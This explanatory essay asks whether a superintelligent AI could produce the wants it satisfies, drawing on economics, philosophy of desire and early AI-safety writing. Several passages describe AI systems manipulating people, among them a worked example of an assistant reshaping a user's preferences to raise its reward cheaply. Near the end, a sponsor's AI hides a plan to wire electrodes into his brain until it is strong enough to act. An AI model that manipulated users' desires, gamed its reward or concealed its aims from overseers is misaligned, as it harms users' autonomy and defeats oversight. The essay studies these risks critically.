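# Whether a superintelligent system could produce the desires it satisfies

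## The argument that a system could produce the wants it satisfies

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems are built to give people what they want. A recommender system, the software that picks a user's next video or article, estimates what that user would like, and developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Such a system can do well by finding out what a person wants and supplying it, or by changing what the person wants into something it can more easily supply. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI could cause harm and how to prevent it, worry about the second method, especially when a system controls much of a person's experience. The extreme case is a system more capable than any human that generates most of what someone sees and hears.

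In 1958, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained that suppliers use advertising to create the demand they then meet. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies this complaint to an economy in which AI does much of the cognitive work. A system there could become very good at satisfying "wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". Besides creating new wants, it could strengthen a want the person already has or reduce many interests to one.

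### Desire, belief and preference

A desire, or want, is a state that disposes a person to bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes this as the most widely held theory and gives the example of Janet, who craves a mango but has none in the house and doesn't feel like shopping. She isn't trying to get one, but she would if it were more convenient, and on this theory that disposition is her desire. Some philosophers instead identify desire with a disposition to take pleasure in the thing desired. If a system left someone pursuing an experience that gave no enjoyment, it would have produced a desire on the first theory but not on the second.

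Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". Roughly, a belief that doesn't match the world ought to change, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world gives a person some reason to change the world. A system that adjusts people's wants to match what it can supply does the reverse, changing the desire to fit the world.

Beliefs can still change desires. Someone who learns that fluoride prevents tooth decay may start to want fluoride toothpaste, and may stop wanting it if they come to doubt that fluoride works. This desire is instrumental, because the toothpaste is a means to healthy teeth. The person's intrinsic desires, which are for things wanted at least partly for their own sake, can stay the same throughout. So a system could change what a person wants to buy by changing only their beliefs. The more ambitious claim is that it could also change intrinsic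 desires.

A preference ranks one option over another. For example, a person can desire both tea and coffee but prefer tea. Economists and AI researchers usually model desires as preferences because they can turn a large and consistent enough set of rankings into numbers that a program can maximise.

### Alignment, reward and superintelligence

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use "alignment" to mean making an AI system act according to people's preferences, broadly construed. Developers cannot give a system the preferences themselves, so they give it a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. In alignment work this rule is usually a model of what people prefer, which developers fit to ratings, choices or clicks. Training then adjusts the system towards higher scores.

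Carroll and colleagues point out that existing techniques represent a person's preferences with a single, unchanging reward function. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) likewise write that most work on alignment treats preferences as fixed targets, external to the system that pursues them. If the system can change a person's preferences, a high score no longer shows that it has served the person well.

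A superintelligent system greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, according to the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard in 2014. IEEE's *hyper intelligence* paraphrases this definition. In 2026, the US legislators Sanders and Casar set a lower threshold in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. One of its two tests is whether a system can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks.

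The difference between these definitions probably matters little here. To produce wants, a system has to excel at predicting how experiences change what a particular person wants, and be in a position to supply those experiences. It could do both without being exceptional at physics. If a system is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, it is safer to assume that it can make these predictions, but the definition doesn't imply that it is in a position to supply the experiences.

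### The premises

In its barest form the argument runs as follows.

1. What a person desires depends on what that person has experienced.
2. A system that controls enough of a person's experience can therefore choose among the desires that the person could come to have.
3. The system can predict which inputs lead to which desire.
4. The system's score rises with the match between outcomes and the person's wants.
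5. So the system can raise its score by moving the wants.

Hardly anyone disputes a weak reading of the first premise. Some desires may be innate, such as those for food and gentle touch, but no baby is born wanting a particular ice hockey team to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes a proposal that people acquire new intrinsic desires by learning from reward. A small child wants to be dry and full, and its mother's presence often comes just before both. By association, the child comes to want her presence for its own sake, whether or not it understands that she is the one who makes it dry and full. This is one of several proposals, and other philosophers think that reasoning can also produce intrinsic desires. If it is right, whoever controls which experiences occur together has some control over what a person comes to want.

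Kanwal and Tran collect further evidence from psychology and economics. After making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. The effect appears most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, which limits how far it generalises. Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that express an identity, and abstract values that persist for much longer. A change in someone's choice of snack is therefore poor evidence that their idea of a good life could also change.

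In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing all reflect stable preferences responding to new information, by which they meant chiefly prices and incomes. On that view, a system would never change a person's underlying wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists several reasons to doubt this. Behaviour shifts with hormones, blood sugar and age. People remember caring about things that no longer interest them, and it would be strange to insist that only their beliefs about those things had changed. Self-restraint is hard to understand unless a person's future appetites can differ from their present ones. These are good reasons to think that some changes in preference are more than responses to information. But even if Stigler and Becker were right, a system that controlled someone's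 information and prices could still redirect much of what that person pursued, so the practical worry would remain, though it would have to be described differently.

The difficulty in the second premise is the word "enough". The system would use simulated experience, which covers anything a system generates for a person, from a conversation partner to a complete virtual environment. This experience could include engineered stimuli, which are inputs the system designs or selects for their effect on the person. A person's reachable desires are those that some available sequence of inputs would bring the person to have, and there could be many or few of them. Carroll and colleagues, in their formal model of changing preferences, stipulate that every mental state they consider is reachable. That is reasonable in a model, but whether it is true of a real person is an open empirical question.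 Parents and boarding schools control much of a child's experience, yet they cannot simply choose what the child will want as an adult.

Part of what they lack is prediction, the subject of the third premise. A system that learns a user's values, biases and emotional weak points to help that user also learns which arguments and appeals would work on them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) contrasts this with advertising and propaganda, which have to appeal to many people at once. The paper calls the gradual result "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of the user's preferences. It warns of this risk but does not measure it. Predicting which appeal will work tonight is also much easier than predicting what someone will want next year.

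The fourth premise describes how developers score a system, and that scoring can reward the system for changing what people want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a form of this problem first worked out for recommender systems, which gain an incentive to shift users' preferences towards states that are easier to satisfy. The conclusion therefore follows only if a condition missing from the list above also holds, namely that some reachable want is easier to satisfy than the one the person already has.

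### A case with two goods

Suppose a user rates good A at 10 and good B at 2. A system earns the user's rating of whatever it delivers, minus its costs. Supplying A costs 8 and supplying B costs 1. Three sessions with the user, costing 1 each, would swap the two ratings.

| Plan | Rating on delivery | Cost of supply | Cost of sessions | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver A | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
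| Deliver B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap the ratings, then deliver B | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Changing the want first nets 6, compared with at most 2 for serving the existing want. The user rates the result at 10 either way, so the whole gain comes from providing something that takes fewer resources to supply. Anyone who looked only at satisfaction on delivery would see no difference between the first plan and the third.

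The swap is worthwhile only if the sessions cost less than 7 in total. If the user comes back ten times and the new ratings hold, delivering A nets 20, while changing the want first nets 87, because the system runs the sessions once and saves by supplying B every time. If A cost only 3 to supply, serving the existing want would net 7 and the swap would no longer be worthwhile. A partial change can also be enough. Sessions that raised the user's rating of B from 2 to 8 would net 4, still more than the 2 from delivering A, but the user would be less satisfied than with A.

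The argument also applies when money isn't involved. If a system is scored only on satisfaction, wants that it often fails to satisfy lower its score, which gives it a reason to steer people away from them, as it would from expensive wants.

For many goods, the problem might fade as systems become more capable, since a very capable system could supply A cheaply. But Ruan expects some scarcities to outlast even very capable AI, including land, energy, human attention and positional goods, whose value depends on how one person's share compares with another's. If everyone in a town wants to be its most admired resident, no system can satisfy them all, however intelligent it is, and the remaining way to raise the score is to get most of them to want something else.

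### What "downstream of AI inputs" has to mean

The user's new want for B came from experience, but presumably so did the old want for A. If "the AI caused it" meant only that experience with an AI system helped cause the desire, the complaint would apply equally to every book, friend and school. The complaint must therefore be about the system's choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, in which one event depends on another if it would not have occurred without the other. By analogy, a desire is downstream of AI inputs if it would have been different had the system chosen different inputs. The want for B is downstream because the user would have gone on wanting A without those three sessions. Thirst during a long AI-generated film is not downstream if the viewer would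 have become thirsty whatever the film.

Under Lewis's definition, the comparison must keep history as it was up to the moment of choice and change only what follows. Suppose a music service plays jazz to a woman because she loves jazz. Had it played metal that evening, she would still have loved jazz, so that evening's choice did not cause her love of jazz. Lewis rules out reasoning that she would have been a metal fan in that case because the service plays people what they love. He calls such reasoning backtracking. Without this rule, a system that merely responded to people's tastes would appear to cause them. For cases that involve chance, Lewis requires only that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. Claims about human wants will nearly always need this weaker version.

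Whether a system influenced a want depends on which alternatives are compared. Suppose a system introduces a man to chess the day before a friend would have done so. The system caused his interest, but he would have developed the same interest without it. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction baseline, which is how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. By that standard, the system did not influence him. But if it could also have put him off chess for good by arranging a few humiliating defeats, then his interest does depend on which inputs it chose, and is downstream in the sense defined above. A system that runs most of someone's environment is also making a choice when it leaves a want alone, and it may be able to predict the result.

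A desire can also be downstream of a system without being manufactured by it. A desire is manufactured if a system selected it and then produced it by its choice of inputs. A recommender that picked videos at random could leave a viewer with a passion for sailing that other videos would not have produced, but the passion would not be manufactured, because nothing had selected it. Neither term implies that the desire is bad for the person. Someone might ask an AI tutor to make them love geometry, and be glad when it worked.

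### Three questions inside one argument

Talk of AI systems "making people want things" tends to run together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

The first three premises concern whether a system could control a person's desires. That depends on how many different desires the person could be led to have, how precisely the system could produce a particular one, how long it would last, and whether the system could change intrinsic desires as well as instrumental ones. Experiments on people can test this for the inputs that exist now, but for a superintelligent system we can only infer from those results and from theory.

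Training would not necessarily reward a system for using such control. If each session in the example above carried a penalty of 3, the system could still swap the ratings, but the total penalty would be 9 and its score would fall. In other cases, changing a want might raise the score, but no available input can change it. Even when a higher-scoring plan exists, training may not find it.

A system that does use this control raises the question of what alignment means. The third plan, at a total cost of 4, supplied something worth 10 by the ratings the user held on delivery and 2 by the ratings the user started with. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who endorses the change once it has happened but would have found it horrifying beforehand, and they ask whether the system that caused it still counts as aligned. More data on the system's behaviour would not settle this, because both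 sets of ratings are accurate reports of what the same person wants at different times.

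## 1958 to 2001: advertising, the experience machine and whose desire it is

Decades before recommender systems existed, economists argued about whether people gain anything when suppliers satisfy wants that the suppliers created. In the 1970s philosophers took up the related question of what makes a desire a person's own. Few of these writers had in mind a single source that supplies most of what someone sees and hears, and some of their arguments work only if no such source exists.

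### Galbraith's dependence effect

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked economists' view of demand. Another printing of the chapter, *Consumer Behavior and the Dependence Effect*, opens with the two assumptions he disputed. The first was that wants do not become noticeably less urgent as people satisfy more of them. The second was that wants originate in the consumer, or that economists can at least take them as given. Most work on alignment makes an assumption much like the second.

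Galbraith answers with a story about a man whom demons visit every morning and fill with a passion, for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. However odd the passion, it would be kind to get him the goods. But if he had raised the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons.

An odd want may therefore still be satisfied without objection, and Galbraith allows that wants may have frivolous or even immoral origins. He objects only when the process that satisfies a want also creates it. This can happen passively, when one household's new car makes the neighbours want one, or actively, through advertising. Total advertising spending had reached about $10 billion a year by 1956, though not all of it went on creating wants. He compares economists who ignore this creation of wants to a man who collects money for hospital beds while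 the town doctor keeps knocking pedestrians over with his car.

His formal conclusion is more cautious than his tone. He says that economists can no longer assume that people are better off at a higher level of production, because higher production also brings more wants. Welfare might be the same at both levels. So when a supplier has created a want, satisfying it is weak evidence that the person has benefited, though it may still have done them some good.

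He also makes a stronger claim, that wants advertisers can create are not very urgent. Nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food, and in Galbraith's view only people far removed from physical need can be persuaded this way. This claim is easier to attack.

### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek published a reply to Galbraith in 1961, which is reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (DiLorenzo, 2025). Hayek accepts that people would not want most things if nobody produced them. He thinks innate wants are probably only food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by watching others enjoy things. But he argues that nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, so if Galbraith were right, a taste for Jane Austen would count for little. He also sees nothing wrong with schools deliberately teaching children to like poetry.

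Hayek's example is a good reply to the claim that contrived wants are unimportant, but a weaker one to the claim about evidence. A pupil's love of poetry may well enrich the pupil's life, but the love alone can't establish that, because a school could also teach children to love advertising jingles. Hayek's readers accept the example because they already believe, on other grounds, that literature is worth loving.

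Hayek also argues that no producer can determine what people want. He complains that Galbraith implies otherwise, without quite asserting it, by describing wants as "dependent on" production or as its "fruit". Every producer tries to influence consumers, but its success depends on what its rivals do and on many other influences. Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could determine people's wants. He adds that even if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, the example of other people would soon outweigh it.

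Galbraith's claim, however, was about production as a whole. Two car makers promote different cars, but both encourage people to want a car, and competition between them doesn't cancel that shared message. Using several competing AI systems would likewise give a person only partial protection. If every system scores higher when users' wants are easy to satisfy, the scoring rewards all of them for pushing users toward such wants.

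A toy calculation shows how much Hayek's argument depends on many sources of influence. Suppose the strength of someone's want, on a scale from 0 to 10, settles at the average of twenty equal influences. A producer that controls one of them can raise the want by at most half a point, while a system that controls eighteen can raise it by up to nine. Real influences are not equal and don't simply add up, and one friend can outweigh years of advertising. But the calculation suggests that Hayek was describing markets with many participants and had not found a limit on how far anyone can shape human desire.

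If one system supplies most of a person's inputs, much of what Hayek relied on is missing, because the system has few rivals and the "great many other influences" mostly reach the person through it. Even the example of other people is not independent if those people are simulated or take advice from the same system. Hayek's point about literature still holds, since people can learn a want from others and be better off for having it. Perhaps no system can determine people's wants, however many of their inputs it controls. But that would have to be because people resist such control, since other producers and neighbours would no longer dilute it.

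### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a system with complete control of someone's inputs, though for a different purpose. In *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), neuropsychologists could stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience the person desired. The person would float in a tank with electrodes attached, thinking and feeling that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and believing that it was really happening. They would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after them.

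Nozick expects readers to refuse and gives three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. And the machine confines them to a reality that humans made. If he is right, something matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside, and hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life go well, is false.

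Nozick's machine supplies the experiences its customers choose without shaping their desires, whereas in the argument about superintelligence the system also influences what people want. Nozick's set-up would allow such influence, because a customer who comes out of the tank chooses the next two years of experiences with tastes that the last two years helped to form. A company that preferred customers with inexpensive tastes could use those two years to instil such tastes. Nozick does not discuss this possibility, and his question did not require him to.

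He also describes a "transformation machine", which turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, and a "result machine", which produces in the world any result they would have produced. The transformation machine is closest to the present problem because it changes the person, but it follows the instructions of the person as they were before the change. A system that manufactured desires would instead choose the sort of person first.

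In 1989 Nozick added that contact with reality is important whether or not anyone wants it, and that people want it because it is important. He therefore denied that the machine is defective merely because people happen to want such contact. Suppose a system first removed a man's wish for contact with reality and then connected him to the machine. If a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, the man has lost nothing by being cut off, because he no longer wants that contact, but on Nozick's view he has still lost something.

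The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that theories based on satisfying desires already have trouble because they imply that life in the machine would be better for the minority of people who would like to plug in. A system that could change desires could make most people want to plug in.

### Reversing the machine

For decades philosophers treated the refusal to plug in as nearly decisive against hedonism. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested whether the refusal could instead reflect status quo bias, a dislike of abandoning the life one is used to, whether real or simulated. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and to say whether they wanted to leave. In one version they would return to a maximum-security prison, in another to life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco,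 and a third version did not describe the life outside.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias altogether by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Participants had to decide which life would be best for Boris. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed Boris's case so that both lives would be equally enjoyable. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, went back to asking people about themselves, and varied whether their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own.

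| Choice | Participants | Chose the machine | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plug in, as in Nozick's 1974 version | 79 | 16% | Weijers (2013) |
| Stay in the machine or return to prison | 24 | 87% | De Brigard |
| Stay in the machine or return to wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% | De Brigard |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 82 | 54.5% | Weijers (2013) |
| Boris, with equal pleasure | 81 | 10% | Rowland |
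| Accept a permanent place in a machine | 140 | 42% | Weijers (2018) |
| The same, after family and friends have accepted | 101 | 68% | Weijers (2018) |

De Brigard's groups were so small that the difference between the prison and Monaco versions comes to about nine students. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% of his participants chose reality, but that figure comes from the prison version, in which hardly anyone would expect people to leave the machine.

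Status quo bias probably explains only part of the refusal. Weijers attributes 16 of the roughly 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and his own case of Boris to cutting distracting details, and 12 to having people choose for a stranger. He attributes the other 12 to giving the stranger an equal history in both lives, the change aimed at status quo bias.

Rowland adds that people can value reality and still give it up for enough pleasure. That would explain why far more students would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. When Rowland made the two lives equally pleasurable, 73 of 81 participants chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Still,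 Boris lost no pleasure by living in reality, so a very slight preference for it would have been enough for participants to choose it. Together, the surveys suggest that most people care about contact with reality to some degree, and that many would give it up for something else they value.

If De Brigard is even partly right that people tend to want the life they already have, a system that supplied a simulated life for long enough could make people want that life without persuading them. None of the participants had lived in an experience machine, though, so the surveys record how people respond to a description of one.

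The rise from 42% to 68% is also relevant to Hayek's view that the example of other people would protect consumers from a single producer, because here other people's choices made the machine more attractive. Weijers interprets the rise to mean that relationships make up about half of what people value in reality, but the survey results don't show whether people were valuing relationships or copying their friends.

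In the same data, people who were more interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed during the previous week were more willing to accept a place. Weijers warns that he did not correct for the large number of variables he tested. Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded* quotes Nozick predicting in 2000 that many people would choose to spend most of their time in virtual reality, and that the rest would find this disturbing. If familiarity with the technology does make people more willing to live in it, a system could also change their desire to stay out.

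### Sour grapes

People also adjust their wants to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. The fox in the fable acquires a false belief about the grapes, whereas a fox with an adaptive preference would stop wanting them. Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from a fox who no longer wants them does him no harm, even if he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them.

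Elster did not think every adjustment of this kind is suspect. A Stoic who trains herself to want only what is within her power also ends up content with what she has, but she is deliberately acting on a desire about which desires to have. Elster calls this character planning. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, through a process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Two people with the same few options can therefore be equally content and differ only in whether they became so through planning or adaptation.

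In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) argues that the results differ as well, because character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. A fox who disdains the grapes it can't reach, but still loves sweet fruit and would eat identical grapes from a lower branch, has preferences that fit together badly. Someone who has deliberately lost interest in fruit does not have this problem.

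Elster also proposed a practical check. If a person is free to do something and free not to do it, their desire to do it can't result from having no alternative. This works for the fox, whose preference came from a lack of options. But a system that controlled someone's experience could leave every option open and change only which option the person wanted. The user who has come to prefer the cheap good could ask for the expensive one at any time, so the new preference would pass Elster's check. It could pass Bovens's too, if the system changed the neighbouring preferences until they all fit together.

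Designed experience fits neither of Elster's categories well, because it follows a plan that the person whose character changes did not make. Elster treats manipulation by others as a separate matter, but he still gives a reason to ask how a preference came about even when the preference itself looks healthy.

### Frankfurt and endorsement

Suppose a woman named Ines wants to learn the cello and play in an amateur orchestra. For two years, a system generates most of what she sees and hears. It could help her find a teacher and an orchestra with a vacant seat, but that would be expensive, and a simulated aviary costs almost nothing to run. So it sets out to make her want to breed simulated birds instead. Without ever lying to her, it chooses the films she watches, times her small successes and supplies companions who care about birds, until she loves the aviary and has no interest in the cello.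 It also makes her want to be someone who loves birds, and she now thinks her musical ambition was vanity.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published the best-known account of what makes a desire someone's own. Sider sets out its vocabulary in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire they actually act on. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will.

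These last two ideas matter because people can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* gives Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for drugs to understand her patients, but does not want to take any. She has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. An unwilling addict does have a second-order volition, which is not to be moved by the craving, but acts on it anyway and so does not have the will they want. Frankfurt calls someone who does not care which desires move them a "wanton".

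Ines has no such conflict. She wants to tend the birds, and she acts on that desire, which is the one she would choose to act on. If the system had changed only her first-order desire, she might have resembled the unwilling addict, unable to leave the aviary and wishing she still cared about music. Frankfurt's account would then have revealed a problem, but it doesn't, because the system also changed her second-order desires.

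Requiring a system to satisfy only desires that a person endorses would therefore reduce the gain from swapping desires without ruling the swap out. In the earlier example, a system netted 6 by changing which of two goods the user wanted, compared with 2 for serving the existing want. If two further sessions, each reducing the net gain by 1, would also make the user glad of the change, the plan would still net 4. Requiring a third-order desire would only give the system one more desire to produce. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires, and that it is unclear why they should have special authority. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire decisively, so that no further question arises about whether they stand behind it. But decisive identification is also a state of mind, and the right sequence of experiences might produce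 it.

Frankfurt's 1971 article hints that a desire's history matters. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, he says that people feel a lack of free will when their will conflicts with their second-order volitions, or when they realise that the match between the two "is not his own doing". Ines might feel this lack if she learned what the system had done. But she doesn't know, and if the system has prepared her well enough, she may not mind when she finds out. In 1975, however, Frankfurt wrote that how a person came to identify with a desire is irrelevant to whether they act on it freely.

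Frankfurt's position has some merit. Anyone who denies that the desire is Ines's own is telling a competent adult that her considered view of her own life does not count. Parents, employers and governments have often said this to people whose choices they disliked. Frankfurt can also agree that the system wronged her, since the desire could be fully hers now even though nobody had the right to produce it.

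### What a historical condition adds

The philosopher John Christman argued in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire depends partly on how the desire developed. On his account, the person is autonomous if they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

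Suppose Ines had seen the system's whole plan in the first week, including its predictions of what each film would do to her. She still wanted to play the cello then, so she would very probably have resisted. Unlike Frankfurt's account, Christman's therefore implies that she is not autonomous with respect to her love of birds, however warmly she endorses it.

The verdict is less secure if she sees the plan later, since by the last month she might read it with amusement and carry on. Christman asks how the desire developed, which is a reason to give weight to her reaction in the first week. But a more careful system could spend the first few months making her relaxed about outside influence on her tastes, and only then introduce the birds. She might then never resist them. Christman could reply that her new attitude to influence must also pass the test, and that if she would have resisted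 that change, the later desire is suspect too. This seems right, but the same question then arises about her earliest attitudes, which she acquired before she could reflect on anything.

Christman's ban on whatever inhibits reflection clearly covers hypnosis, drugs and exhaustion. It may not cover a system that encourages Ines to reflect for an hour every evening and supplies everything she reflects on.

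Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a case that isolates the role of a person's history. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth, her equally talented colleague, cares about many other things and works less. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires psychologists to study Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values. Beth wakes up as Ann's psychological twin in the relevant respects. When she reflects on her new values, she endorses them completely.

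Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth is not. Because the two women's minds no longer differ in any relevant way, no test of a person's present state of mind alone can distinguish them. The difference is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life and left her with values she cannot in practice shed. Anyone who does not share Mele's reaction can side with Frankfurt and say that Beth's values are now her own, even though the dean treated her appallingly.

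It's harder to say what Mele's condition implies about Ines. She watched, compared, reflected and changed her mind over two years, and the system worked through the capacities that the brainwashers bypassed. If predicting and exploiting someone's capacities counts as bypassing them, the condition excludes her case, but it may also exclude that of a gifted teacher who knows exactly which book will win a pupil over. If it doesn't count, Ines's new desire meets the condition, and the system can slowly get the same result that the dean got quickly.

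Even so, a historical condition has one practical advantage. An examiner who looked only at Ines's answers would find a contented woman with consistent preferences, but one who could also read the system's records might find that it had selected the desire in advance, and why.

### Nobody chose their own upbringing

The obvious objection to any historical condition on owning a desire is that nobody chose the history that formed them. Children acquire a language, a cuisine and often a religion before they can assess them. If people owned only the desires whose origins they had chosen, they would own none. Hayek's reply to Galbraith has the same structure.

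Christman and Mele can answer that their conditions only exclude certain histories and don't require anyone to have created themselves. But this answer works only if the excluded histories differ in a principled way from ordinary ones, and Derk Pereboom's *Living Without Free Will* (2001) argues at length that they don't.

Pereboom describes four versions of a murder. In each, Professor Plum deliberates, kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and endorses the desire he acts on.

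1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control his reasoning from moment to moment with radio-like technology.
2. Neuroscientists created him and programmed him at the start of his life to reason in a largely selfish way, but cannot control him afterwards.
3. He is an ordinary human being, and his family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to prevent it.
4. He is an ordinary human being with a normal upbringing, in a world where earlier physical causes determine everything that happens.

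Most readers will say that Plum is not to blame when the neuroscientists control him directly. Pereboom argues that no difference between one version and the next is large enough to change this judgement, so Plum is not to blame in the last version either. Philosophers who reject this conclusion can either insist that Plum is responsible even under direct control, so long as he reasons and endorses his motives in the right way, or find a difference that matters between two of the versions.

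One possible difference is that somebody else selected the outcome in the first two versions. Pereboom replies that a machine that had no designer and came into existence by chance could have the same effects on Plum, and that Plum would be no more to blame. If so, Plum's blame doesn't depend on whether anyone selected his motives.

Ines's case most resembles the version with the strict upbringing, but it raises a different issue, because nobody wants to punish her for loving birds. The issue is whether giving her the aviary is good evidence of having served her well, and that does depend on what selected the desire. The system picked birds because they were cheap to supply, so her wanting them reflects the system's costs and is weak evidence that they are good for her. If a tutor had picked the same desire because people like Ines tend to thrive on it, her wanting the birds would be better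 evidence, though she would have had no more say in what she wanted.

Ordinary upbringings also differ from hers in how much the person's own reactions can change the result. Parents who want a cellist often get a child who hates practising, and they usually have to give in. Teachers, friends and rivals influence the child in other directions, much as Hayek's producers do. If Ines had grown bored with birds in the first month, the system would have noticed and tried other films and companions until her interest returned. If the system was good enough, her reactions could change its methods but not the result. This difference is one of degree. A closed community that watches for and corrects every doubt in its children is closer to the system than to an ordinary family, and the same complaint applies to it.

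## 2004 to 2014: first arguments about superintelligence and human wants

Christman and Mele judge a desire by how it was formed, but the first writers on superintelligence looked at what people would want after learning and thinking more. They were trying to decide what goal to give a very capable system, and found that many simple goals would reward it for changing people.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

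*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, which is box B.

The proposal extends this to everyone. A superintelligent system should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and "had grown up farther together". It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and visibly stop if they are too unpredictable or contradictory. To work out these wishes, it would approximate what would happen if someone gave a person new knowledge, had them think for a year and watched their opinions develop over fifty years.

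Yudkowsky tries to keep several influences out of the result. Factual mistakes are the easiest to justify leaving out, while desires that people disown are harder. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, ostensibly to protect others but really because he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. The process therefore leaves this desire out. It checks whether Fred would want a desire to count before working out what he wants overall, much as Frankfurt gives weight to desires about desires.

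The process also shouldn't model the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell, because people develop in company, which helps make them kinder. But it need not follow every social influence. Yudkowsky's example of something it can leave out is searching for "the most appealing trash-talk TV show", which comes close to excluding engineered stimuli.

Programmers also get no larger say than anyone else, and they may switch the system off but not steer it. The system should not argue with people, or even show them its reasoning, because they might start asking it for answers instead of working out their own philosophies. This would rule out the friendliest version of the system that won Ines over to birds, one that openly explained to her why she really wanted birds.

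Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, says developers should pursue this goal only if they are extremely confident they can align a system with complicated targets. So even if extrapolation is the right goal, it is a poor choice for a first attempt.

### Perverse instantiation

Yudkowsky also warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, which would meet its goal without making anyone happier. Bostrom described systems that meet a goal by altering the people the goal is about, which he called a form of perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a set of reading-group notes on his book, explains the term as a request that turns out to be "most satisfiable in unforeseen and destructive ways".

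*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from that book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers, being charming and making money. As the AI improves, the sponsor becomes more satisfied. Then the AI works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. If the sponsor could still stop it, the AI might hide the idea until it was strong enough to go ahead. Years of good service would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do once it had other options.

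Forbidding one method may only lead a system to find another. Danaher (2014), in an essay for the think tank IEET, goes through a series of examples from Bostrom. A system told to make people smile could paralyse their faces into smiles. If its instructions ruled out interfering with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal were happiness instead, it could keep people's pleasure centres on a permanent "bliss loop".

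These examples alter pleasure rather than desire. Bostrom notes that the sponsor might not have wanted to be pleased in this way. That wouldn't affect the score of a system judged on pleasure, but a system judged on whether the sponsor gets what he wants would lower its score by implanting the electrodes while he still didn't want them. It would have to make him want them first, or make him want something else that was easy to supply.

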